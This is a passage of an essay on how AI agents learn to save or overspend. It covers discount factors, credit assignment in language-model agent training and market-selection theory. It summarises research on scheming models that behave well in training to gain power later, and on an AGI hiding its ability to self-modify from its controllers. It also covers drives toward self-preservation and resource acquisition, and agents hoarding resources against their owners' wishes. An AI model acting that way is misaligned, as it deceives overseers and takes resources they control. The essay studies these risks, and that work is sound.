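Researchers often summarise γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights it gives to an endless series of rewards. The horizon is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 20 for γ = 0.95, and 100 for γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually rather than dropping to zero at the horizon. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, and one 500 steps away has less than 1%.

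The end of an episode, by contrast, is a sharp cut-off. If the episode ends after two periods, the best policy for the 120 units is 60, 60, 0. Consuming nothing in a third period would give a utility of minus infinity, the log of zero, but no reward in training reflects this. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a fixed end date is also time-consistent. It never revises its plan, because the date doesn't move as the agent approaches it.

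If the horizon instead moves forward with the agent, the agent always plans for the current period and the next. It consumes 60 units in the first period and plans to consume the other 60 in the second. But in the second period it also plans for the third, so it splits the remaining 60 into 30 and 30. The inattentive agent described earlier follows the same path. A real agent trained on two-period episodes could end up with either kind of horizon, depending on whether it learned to count periods from the start or to provide for the next one.

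| Training set-up | Path | Score over three periods |
|---|---|---|
| Three-period episode, γ = 1 | 40, 40, 40 | 11.07 |
| Three-period episode, γ = 0.5 | 69, 34, 17 | 10.60 |
| Episode ends after two periods | 60, 60, 0 | −∞ |
| Always looks two periods ahead | 60, 30, 30 | 10.90 |

A moving horizon can also make an agent save forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on for as long as it waits. An agent that sees only the current step and the next always sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and so have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs, presumably because most strategic games don't have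 rewards like these.

### Why a learner may do better with a shorter horizon

Developers often train an agent with a lower γ than they use to evaluate it. For example, researchers score Atari agents on their undiscounted total but typically train them with γ below 1 (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022, *POMRL*). A lower γ shortens the agent's horizon, which saves computation. It can also improve the long-run score when the agent has little data, an effect that Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) set out to explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

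Their agent uses data to estimate how its actions change the world, and then works out the best policy for that estimated model. The task comes with its own discount factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a lower γ. Its loss is the gap between its policy and the best possible one when both run in the real environment and γ_eval sets the weights. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is no larger than

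R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/p) / 2n].

R is the largest possible reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation. N is the number of policies that would be optimal, given the rewards and the chosen γ, under at least one possible set of rules for how actions change the situation.

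The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness, which the agent would incur even with a perfect model. If R = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, the highest possible total discounted reward is 100. The term is then 99 when γ = 0, 90 when γ = 0.9, and zero when γ = 0.99.

The rest of the bound covers the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² is 200 when γ = 0.9 and 20,000 when γ = 0.99, because small errors add up over a long plan. N also rises with γ. An agent with γ = 0 takes the largest immediate reward, so it has only one policy to consider. As γ approaches 1, a large share of all policies could be the best one, and the agent has more chances to pick a policy that only looks good in its faulty model. This loss halves whenever n quadruples, so the γ that minimises the whole bound rises as data accumulates.

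Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten situations and two actions each. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long, and evaluated it at γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 on average, even with 50 records. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) replicated the pattern and calculated that, in environments like these, the bound favours γ = 0 below about 50,000 observations and the full γ only above about 900,000. The bound therefore explains the direction of the effect but is much too conservative for a developer to use in choosing γ.

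A shortage of computation has the same effect as a shortage of data. Jiang and colleagues also gave a planner an accurate simulator for a benchmark problem and let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. This complicates the argument that agents with limited computation should stockpile resources. The same limit gives them a reason to plan less far ahead, and they will not keep reserves for distant needs they never consider.

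The low γ in these experiments is a case of as-if discounting, much like the effect of noisy forecasts on people. At least while γ stays fixed, it makes an agent impatient but not present-biased. Suppose the 120-unit agent starts with γ = 0.5 because its model is poor, consumes 69 units, and then learns enough to plan with γ = 1. It will split the remaining 51 units evenly instead of consuming 34 and then 17 as planned. The agent thus revises its plan towards saving, whereas a present-biased agent revises towards spending.

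Experience should therefore lengthen an agent's horizon. Khetarpal and colleagues extended the analysis to an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it learns, and found that it could plan further ahead as the number of tasks grew. But *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) argues that shorter horizons may be especially useful when an agent can't observe everything that matters, as in most practical problems.

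Lefebvre and Durand also draw on a result that implies mild discounting in training may have no effect on what the agent does. If the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the best policy stops changing once γ rises above some threshold below 1. Suppose the agent in the 120-unit example could consume only in blocks of ten. Any γ above about 0.88 would then lead it to consume 40 units in each of the three periods, because moving a block to an earlier period would reduce its total discounted reward.

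### From short tasks to long ones

Developers can't run training episodes for years, so it matters whether a policy learned on short tasks also works on long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies this for agents that navigate to a goal. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that takes the best route between any two nearby points can also take the best route between distant ones.

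The proof repeatedly doubles the distance the agent can travel. It assumes that the agent always heads for a distant goal in the same direction as it would for a suitable waypoint on the way. If the agent can reach everything within a distance c, it can then reach a goal at 2c through a waypoint, then a goal at 4c, and so on. The agent must first master short trips from every starting point, and the long trips can't involve places it has never seen. It must also judge distances consistently, so that the direct distance to a goal is never greater than the distance through a waypoint.

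Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the share of successes that remains after each doubling. In a simple navigation task, a method that builds the distance rule into the neural network had an η of about 0.8, so after three doublings it would succeed about half as often as on short trips. Methods with a weaker version of the rule had an η of about 0.5, so they would succeed about an eighth as often. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals no more than 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods did much better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

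Saving is a harder case than navigation. The best route to a distant place begins with the best route to some nearer place, so an agent that knows the short routes already knows how to begin. With a budget, the right first step depends on the number of periods. The agent should consume 60 units first in a two-period task but 40 in a three-period task, so perfect play in the short task gives no direct practice in the long one. An agent would have to learn the general rule of dividing what it has by the number of periods left, and two-period episodes reward that rule and "spend half, then the rest" equally. Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about how such agents would manage a budget.

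### How language-model agents learn long tasks

Language-model agents work through a task in turns. In each turn, the model writes reasoning, takes an action such as calling a software tool, and reads the result. In a typical set-up, such as the one in *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent gives a final answer after a series of turns and receives a single reward of 1 or 0 for the whole attempt.

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

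advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, each success has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure has one of about −0.6. Training then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed attempt less likely. All turns in an attempt receive the same advantage, without discounting, so a decision on turn 2 to save some compute for turn 40 gets as much credit as the actions on turn 40.

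This favours saving within a task, but the signal is crude. A wasteful turn in a successful attempt also gets full credit, and only the average over many attempts can separate good turns from bad ones. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it particularly affects saving because the benefits come later. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) identifies reliably crediting decisions far from the final result as a central challenge in training these agents.

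Developers can assign credit more precisely in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in the task, but *RELACE* (2026) notes that the critic needs extra training and makes errors of its own. If the critic's predictions don't account for the agent's later need for a reserve, keeping one will earn no credit. Another way is to compare individual steps across attempts, which is more precise than comparing whole attempts but also noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that mixes the two kinds of comparison in proportions that vary from step to step.

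Another approach is to reward progress during the task, as *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. Its tasks come with automatic checks. In one task, a user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and all other alarms turned off, with one check for each of the three alarms. The method runs the checks after every turn and rewards the agent for any increase in the share it passes. An attempt that fixes two of the three alarms scores higher than one that fixes none, although both fail the task.

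In this method, each turn receives credit for its own progress and all the progress that comes after it, so rewarding early progress doesn't favour short-sighted agents. Saving a resource passes no checks itself, but it still receives credit for later progress. A turn that only looks something up gets exactly the same credit as the turn that follows. A successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one, so the best policy stays the same wherever the task is solvable.

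Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of discounting. They trained models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks that involve everyday apps, once with γ = 0.95 and once with γ = 1.

| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gap for the smallest model is not much larger than the variation between its runs, but the gaps for the other two are clearer. With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a 20-turn success receives 38% of the credit for the outcome, compared with 14% for a 40-turn success. Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. Compared with GRPO, discounting shortened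 attempts by 9% for the smallest model and 20% for the middle one, and it did the most harm on harder tasks because they need the extra turns.

The discounted agents used less of their turn budget because they did less of the early work that would have benefited them by the end. This wasn't saving, since unused turns had no later use.

Undiscounted training supports the claim that reinforcement learning favours the long run, but only up to the end of the task. An agent with a monthly compute allowance and a separate reward for each task is in the same position as the agent whose episode ends after two periods. Its training does not reward it for saving compute for the next task.

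### Inattention and the cost of thinking

Training affects inattention differently from present bias. Paying attention takes effort, and if the reward function penalizes that effort, an agent that ignores something may get more reward than one that checks everything. Training will remove an oversight only if the expected loss of reward from it is larger than the penalty for paying attention.

In the 120-unit example, overlooking the third period lowers the agent's reward by 0.17. Suppose that only some tasks have a third period, and that the agent can find out whether one does by thinking for longer at the start, which lowers its reward by 0.05. Checking raises the expected reward only if more than about three tasks in ten have a third period. If one in ten does, the expected loss from not checking is 0.017, which is less than 0.05, so training will favour the agent that doesn't check.

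Developers have good reason to penalize long reasoning, which uses compute and makes users wait, but the penalty can leave an agent inattentive to rare needs that matter a great deal when they arise. In the related case of the length tax, pressure to finish quickly removed steps that the harder tasks required. Whether the result counts as undersaving depends on the agent's objective. If the objective itself includes limiting compute and waiting time, the agent is right to ignore a rare need, but if the penalty is only there to make training cheaper, the agent saves less than its objective calls for.

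Inattention can also survive training because no attempt avoids it. If every attempt in a group overlooks the same need and fails, all the rewards are zero, so GRPO's advantages are zero too and the model learns nothing from the task. Rewarding partial progress helps only when the attempts in such a group make different amounts of progress. Ma and colleagues found that this was true of 55% of the all-failure groups for their smallest model and 39% for the middle one.

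### Goals that outlast training

An agent might also be more patient than its training horizon suggests. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Such systems would have to care about what happens after the episode, which he defines as the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions.

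One reason to expect such goals is that goals don't usually come with a time limit. A model trained on five-minute maths problems may learn the goal of solving the problem, and that goal need not expire after five minutes. Models may also measure time in steps or words of text instead of days. An agent that learned to spread a budget over 100 steps might do the same when each step takes a week, and would then be planning nearly two years ahead.

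Training never directly rewards goals that extend beyond the episode, and it penalises those that reduce reward within it. Carlsmith imagines a model that would score badly because it spends its five minutes writing to ask the world to solve the problem in the next century. Similarly, in a two-period episode, an agent that saves 40 units for a third period earns a reward of 7.38, while one that spends everything earns 8.19. The 0.81 difference is nearly three times the 0.29 lost to present bias in the full episode, so training would penalise saving beyond the episode more strongly than present bias within it. Saving beyond the episode is more likely to survive if the agent has more than it can usefully spend, because holding a reserve then doesn't reduce its reward.

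Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make far-sighted goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model more practice in thinking about distant consequences. But even a month-long episode would not directly train the model to value outcomes a year away.

Developers who may want agents to care about next year can try rewarding an estimate of the long-run result. Suppose the episode still ends after two periods, but a grader adds a reward for the value of whatever the agent has left. If the grader values the leftover units at their true worth, which is the log of the amount, the best policy is to consume 40, consume 40 and keep 40. If the grader counts them at half their worth, the best policy is to consume 48, consume 48 and keep 24. The agent's saving therefore depends on how the grader values the future, and the grader may be as short-sighted as anyone else. Carlsmith warns that the agent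 may also learn to please the grader instead of pursuing the long-run goal.

Agents can also become patient in other ways. If developers train many agents on two-period episodes but keep only those that do well over three periods, they select for saving that the episodes do not reward. Language models also learn from human text before reinforcement learning, and a model that imitates a careful planner may plan carefully. But human text also contains plenty of poor planning, so imitation could make an agent more or less patient.

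### Keeping agents short-sighted on purpose

In practical applications with little data, developers often choose short-sighted agents, which consider only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand's analysis supports this choice for recommendation systems when today's recommendation doesn't affect what happens later.

AI safety researchers are interested in short-sighted agents for a different reason. An agent that behaves well now in order to misbehave later trades a present gain for a later one, so an agent that never makes such trades should have no reason to deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores such agents and tests the idea with a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A truly short-sighted agent presses the button every time, while a patient one refuses.

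But even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refuse to press the button. It might reason that its earlier and later versions think alike, so if it doesn't press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it was spared the 10-point loss. Or it might be unsure which episode it is in. If the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being past that step expects to lose by pressing. A short-sighted agent could also have the goal of not pressing buttons. And training that rewards only the current episode does not guarantee that the agent will care only about that episode.

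If the proposal worked, the agent would spend its whole budget by the end of the episode, as in the path 60, 60, 0, even if the budget had to last longer. This would not be undersaving, because the agent's objective gives no weight to what happens after the episode. The operator would have to do the saving, for example by releasing a fixed allowance for each episode. The proposal would therefore make the agent somewhat less useful on long projects, but it would also give the agent less reason to accumulate resources or deceive people.

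### Whether agents would correct themselves

Training might remove present bias, but a capable agent might also remove it from itself. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving systems converge on the kind of rational agent that microeconomics describes. They allocate physical and computational resources by a single principle, and they develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. According to the talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), such a system will also want to clarify its goals as part of this process. If it wants to play both chess and checkers, it needs to decide how much each is worth, and it can record the answer in a utility function.

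Undersaving looks like a flaw that this process should correct. A present-biased agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to stop its later self from overspending.

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) warn against taking this for granted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's.) Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and free of cycles and it acts on them. An agent can meet that standard at every moment and still disagree with its future self. For example, a hyperbolic discounter might divide a reward's value by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, it values a reward of 16 due on Tuesday at 8 and a reward of 30 due on Wednesday at 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

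Almost every way of discounting other than a fixed γ leads to such reversals, so Miller and Yampolskiy think that a utility function that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, and that one that came from human preferences might be too. The point about human preferences is stronger, because training does not pick a way of discounting at random, and both a fixed γ and a fixed end date favour consistent behaviour. The warning applies best to goals that training did not directly shape, such as those an agent absorbs from human text or forms about events beyond the episode.

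An inconsistent agent could become consistent by freezing its current discount weights. In the example, it would keep dividing each reward by 1 plus the number of days from Monday to the reward, even after Monday had passed. On Tuesday the two rewards would still be worth 8 and 10, so it would wait.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not change its utility function to remove its present bias, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked such changes. It may dislike changing itself. It may find another way to bind its later self, such as leaving that self with fewer resources. It may hide its ability to change from the people who control it, or have more urgent things to do. And because clocks moving at different speeds run at different rates, a space-faring AGI might lack a single measure of elapsed time. In most of these cases the AGI would only delay the correction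 or achieve it by other means, but a block by the creators could last. Developers who take the sensible precaution of preventing an agent from altering its goals might therefore also preserve its present bias.

A successful correction might still leave some undersaving, because freezing the weights preserves the agent's preferences at that moment. If the present-biased agent rewrites itself in the first period, it locks in weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. It then consumes 60, 30 and 30 and earns 10.90, which is more than 10.78 but less than 11.07. If it rewrites itself before the first period, all three periods lie in the future and have equal weight, so it consumes 40 in each.

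## Whether competition removes agents that save too little

If AI agents still tend to undersave after training and do not correct this themselves, competition might remove them. Economists have studied this idea for firms and investors as the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to the 1950s, when economists used it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Armen Alchian argued that firms do not need to calculate the best policy, because only those that happen to make profits survive.

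Alchian also saw that this argument is limited, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, who may all be doing badly. Competition therefore can't favour unbiased savers unless some already exist. If developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, the models may all share the same bias.

### Who survives in a complete market

The most precise results concern investors who trade with each other indefinitely in a complete market, where, for each possible future situation, they can buy a claim that pays out if it occurs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that when such investors have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and the others lose their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that if total consumption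 in the economy stays within fixed bounds, an investor's survival depends only on their discount factor and beliefs. An investor survives if their consumption does not shrink towards zero.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two factors in a survival index, for the case where the same probabilities apply in every period:

survival index = ln δ − Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)].

Here p(s) is the true probability of outcome s, q(s) is the probability the agent gives it, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The term ln δ is close to zero for a patient agent and more negative for an impatient one. The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the truth and is zero when they are correct and positive otherwise. Any agent whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. The index does not include attitudes to risk.

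The case of log utility shows where the survival index comes from. An agent with log utility consumes a share 1 − δ of its wealth in each period and invests the rest, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities q(s) it assigns them. When outcome s occurs, the agent's wealth is multiplied by δq(s) divided by the price of a claim on s. All agents pay the same price, so the ratio of one agent's wealth to another's is multiplied by δ₁q₁(s)/(δ₂q₂(s)). The average logarithm of this factor is the difference between their survival indices.

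Suppose two such agents have the same beliefs and consume equal amounts at first, but have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. After 100 periods, the patient agent consumes (0.99/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 62, times as much as the impatient one. The impatient agent sold claims on its future income to consume more at the start, as it wanted to, so an agent's disappearance from a market is not evidence that it saved too little.

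Accurate beliefs can make up for impatience. In the table below, an event happens in half of all periods, and the agents differ in how likely they think it is.

| δ | Believed chance of the event | ln δ | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.99 | 70% | −0.010 | 0.087 | −0.097 |

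An impatient agent with correct beliefs would lose to a patient one that put the chance at 60%, but would beat one that put it at 70%. The break-even point is about 64%.

The index also suggests that competition penalizes inattention heavily. An agent that overlooks a possible event acts as if the event were less likely than it is. If an event occurs in one period out of ten but the agent acts as if it occurred in one out of a hundred, the relative entropy is 0.144, and the agent's wealth relative to an accurate rival halves about every five periods. If the agent assigns the event zero probability, the relative entropy is infinite. With log utility, the agent then holds no claim that pays off when the event occurs, so it loses everything the first time that happens.

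### How slowly competition removes present bias

Blume and Easley's agents all discount steadily, but the log-utility case extends easily to an agent with present bias. Suppose the agent lives off its wealth. Its weights on all periods add up to 1 + βδ/(1 − δ), of which the present counts for 1, so it saves the fraction

βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

With δ = 0.99 and β = 0.7, the biased agent saves 98.58% of its wealth in each period, the same share as an unbiased agent with a δ of about 0.986. As in the 120-unit example, knowing about its own bias would not change this choice. An unbiased rival with δ = 0.99 saves 99%. Relative to that rival's wealth, the biased agent's wealth shrinks by 0.43% per period and halves only about every 162 periods.

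The bias makes the agent consume 42% more than it would otherwise, but this only raises its consumption from 1% to 1.42% of its wealth. By the agent's own long-run objective, this is as bad as losing 7% of its wealth at the outset. So the agent has a noticeable loss to correct, but competition would take a very long time to remove the agent.

How long this takes depends on the length of a period. If the agent discounts by 1% a year, its relative wealth takes 162 years to halve. If it discounts by 1% an hour, halving takes about a week. Making decisions more often doesn't by itself speed this up. An agent with a yearly δ of 0.99 that decides monthly still takes about 161 years. For small discount rates, the relative loss per period is roughly (1 − δ)(1/β − 1), so present bias reduces an agent's market share faster if the agent is also impatient. With δ = 0.95 and the same β, relative wealth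 halves every 33 periods.

The values that Laibson and colleagues fitted to US households, β = 0.53 and a yearly δ of 0.99, give a halving time of about 79 years. Even if those households lived off their wealth in a complete market, competition would hardly begin to remove them within a lifetime. AI agents might make many more decisions in a year than people do, but this would matter only if their discounting sped up by the same factor.

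### When the hypothesis fails

The argument that competition removes AI agents that run short is about markets in which some risks can't be insured. For example, an agent usually can't buy a contract that pays out when a software tool fails or a task takes twice as long as expected. In a complete market, an agent can insure against every mishap, so it never has to run short because of bad luck.

Blume and Easley show that selection can favour agents with incorrect beliefs in such incomplete markets. In one of their examples, some traders are too optimistic about what an asset will pay, so they save too much. Their demand raises the asset's price, so traders with correct beliefs find it a poor investment and consume more now. That choice is rational, but it leaves them with too little wealth to survive, and the optimists come to dominate.

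*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists two other conditions under which markets may not select for correct beliefs. One is a correlation between beliefs and discount factors. If the most patient agents tend to have the worst forecasts, their extra saving can keep them in the market, as it does for the patient agent in the table who puts the chance at 60%. The other is consumption that grows too quickly. In a growing economy, an agent that gets little benefit from extra consumption once it is rich has less reason to save for a richer future. It may then lose some of its share of wealth to rivals who are no more patient or accurate.

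Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Market selection*, derive the conditions for survival with far fewer restrictions on utility, beliefs and income, and distinguish survival from influence on prices. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, summarises this line of work as showing that irrational traders sometimes survive even in complete markets, and that those who vanish can still affect prices.

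These failures weaken the case that competition produces good forecasters more than they weaken the case that it rewards saving. In the example with the optimists, competition rewards saving, but the winners save because of a mistake.

### Whether AI agents face this kind of selection

Traders in these models own what they save, but an AI agent usually spends someone else's budget, and whatever it leaves unspent goes back to the owner. An agent that saved a lot of compute last year does not have more this year as a result, and its savings do not go toward training its successor. Its future depends on whether developers keep building on it and customers keep using it.

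*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the strongest argument that competition will shape AI agents anyway. It relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents can differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some agents more than others. An agent doesn't need to own anything to be selected this way, because its fitness is how widely its design spreads.

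Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to adopt the most effective agents they can, because they would otherwise lose to rivals that did. An agent that acquires more resources and influence can often do more for its creator, which helps it spread. By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps enough of its budget to finish long tasks should spread in place of one that runs out halfway.

But Hendrycks also points out that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful. Early spending can produce visible progress, while the benefit of a reserve stays hidden until the agent needs it. Developers and customers often judge agents on short tasks, because long ones are slow and expensive to test. Such tests could favour an agent that undersaves.

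A simple model of adoption shows how much this could matter. Norman finds that, under certain conditions, the consumption shares of equally patient traders with log utility follow an equation from evolutionary game theory known as the replicator dynamics:

new share = old share × own payoff / average payoff.

In Norman's market, a trader's payoff is the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. For AI agents, the payoff could be the success rate that customers see. Suppose two versions of an agent each start with half the users. The version that spends early succeeds at 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, while the version that keeps a reserve succeeds at 75% of short tasks and 60% of long ones.

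If 90% of the tasks customers judge the agents on are short, the early spender succeeds on 76% of tasks and the saver on 73.5%, and after 20 rounds the early spender has 66% of the users. If half the tasks are long, the early spender succeeds on 60% and the saver on 67.5%, and after 20 rounds the saver has 91% of the users. The saver gains users only if more than a fifth of the tasks are long, and that threshold would be higher if customers stopped watching before the long tasks were finished. Competition therefore extends the horizon of training only if customers judge agents over a longer period than the training reward covered.

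### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broader sense, defined by Lewontin's conditions, includes dog breeding, which has made many dogs meek and obedient. Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI depends on the narrower sense, in which nobody chooses which variants survive. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison for AI so far, because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.

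They accept that developers work under strong competitive pressure, but deny that it must favour selfish traits. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and partly because of regulation. They expect selection in AI markets also to follow what customers want and what the law requires.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. People who formally control a technology often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so Hendrycks sees little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. This may be true of a company's decision to deploy a riskier model than it would like. But which way of saving would win depends on what makes a company competitive. A company that pays for its agents' compute wants them to finish their tasks at low cost, so it has reason to drop an agent that runs out of budget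 early and one that holds on to compute it will never use.

Both sides agree that the danger would be greater if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete and centralised human control.

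How close AI is to the second kind of scenario is disputed. Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), welcomes the distinction but thinks the danger is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), argue that regulators can't use the distinction until they can measure when a system has crossed the line.

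The distinction matters for saving because an agent in an ecosystem scenario might pay for its own computing time out of its earnings. It would then own its savings and stop running if it ran out of money. The argument that competition removes agents that run short of money is strongest in this setting.

Suppose that each unit such an agent spends on a venture returns three units half the time and nothing otherwise, and that all its copies share the same luck. Spending everything each round gives the highest average return, but the copies have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten rounds. The Kelly rule, which Blume and Easley discuss as a rule for repeated betting, gives the best long-run growth. Here it means spending a quarter of the money on each venture and keeping the rest, for a typical growth rate of about 6% a round. Copies with independent luck could risk more if they shared their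 winnings, because some would succeed when others failed. But copies of one model may well fail together, because they share weaknesses and may rely on the same tools.

Competition of this kind would favour agents that keep a reserve, even if no agent cared about the future for its own sake. It would act much faster than the gradual loss of market share that removes present bias in a complete market, because bankruptcy removes an agent at once.

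### Selection for the most patient

Even where agents own their savings, competition favours those that save more, including biased agents that save less than their own objectives require. Suppose an unbiased agent has δ = 0.98 and a present-biased one has δ = 0.99 and β = 0.7. The unbiased agent saves 98% of its wealth in each period, as its objective requires. The biased agent saves 98.58%, which is less than its own objective requires. If they start with equal wealth and have the same beliefs, the biased agent has 1.8 times the unbiased agent's wealth after 100 periods.

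The most successful savers may also save more than the people they work for want. Suppose a person with log utility and δ = 0.95 lets an agent manage a fund and pay out some of it in each period. The person would like the agent to pay out 5% and reinvest the rest. After 100 periods, an agent that pays out only 1% will control about 62 times as much wealth as one that starts with the same fund, earns the same returns and pays out 5%. Yet for the person, the low payouts are as bad as losing 56% of the fund at the start, because someone who discounts the future by 5% per period places little value on a much larger fund in the distant future.

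Firms face a related conflict. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners decide how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw as dividends. A firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so eventually a run of losses uses up the reserve and the firm goes bankrupt. Firms that keep more of their earnings may last longer, but their dividends are worth less to their owners.

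A similar process could lead AI agents to accumulate resources, as some safety researchers fear, even if no agent was trained to seek power. But competition would reward hoarding only up to a point. Hendrycks notes that an agent that keeps all its power and resources may be less fit than one that gives some up to create other agents that help it. Money spent on copies is not saved in the ordinary sense, but it can do more to help a design spread than money held in reserve.

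People can also limit hoarding as long as they control the resources. The owner of the fund could replace the agent that pays out only 1%, or withdraw the money. This is easy when payouts are visible and the owner knows what they should be. It is harder when an agent says it needs a large reserve for a long and uncertain project, because the owner may not be able to tell a sensible precaution from saving that only keeps the agent operating.

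## Simulated learners given the household saving problem

A computer can calculate the best amount for a simulated household to save, so a researcher can tell whether the household is keeping a sensible reserve or hoarding, which the owner of a fund may be unable to do. Economists have studied this household saving problem for decades, usually by assuming that the household already knows the best amount. Several have now replaced the household with a reinforcement learner. These learners have no appetites and no human data to learn from, so researchers can use them to test whether optimisation alone teaches an agent to save.

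### The problem and its known answer

In each period, the household receives income it can't fully predict, adds it to its savings and decides how much to consume. The rest earns interest until the next period. The household can't borrow, so if its income falls when it has nothing saved, its consumption must fall too.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) sets up the problem with figures from US data. The household earns 1 unit a quarter when employed and 0.47 when unemployed. An employed household has a 6% chance of being unemployed the next quarter, and an unemployed one has a 39% chance of being employed. The quarterly discount factor is 0.97, and savings earn about 1% a quarter. Interest at that rate doesn't make up for the discounting, so a household with a guaranteed income would have no reason to build up savings. The savings held under the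 best policy are therefore precautionary, like the 11.2 units held by the earner whose income might be 50 or 150.

Anyone who knows these figures can find the best policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the answer stops changing, but the learner doesn't know the chances of losing or finding a job. Its discount factor is fixed, so it has no present bias, and any gap between its saving and the best policy is a mistake.

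### Households that start with the right answer

Kaplowitz's households use Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns to estimate the total future reward that follows each choice. A small neural network estimates the value to the household of entering the next quarter with a given amount saved. The household consumes the amount that maximizes the sum of its current utility and this estimated future value. Once it learns its next income, it raises the estimate if its new position is better than expected and lowers it if the position is worse.

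Before the simulation begins, Kaplowitz trains the network to match the estimates of a fully informed, rational household. The learners therefore start with the right answer, whereas most start out knowing nothing, so any later mistake must come from the learning itself. The main simulation follows 50 households for 50 quarters.

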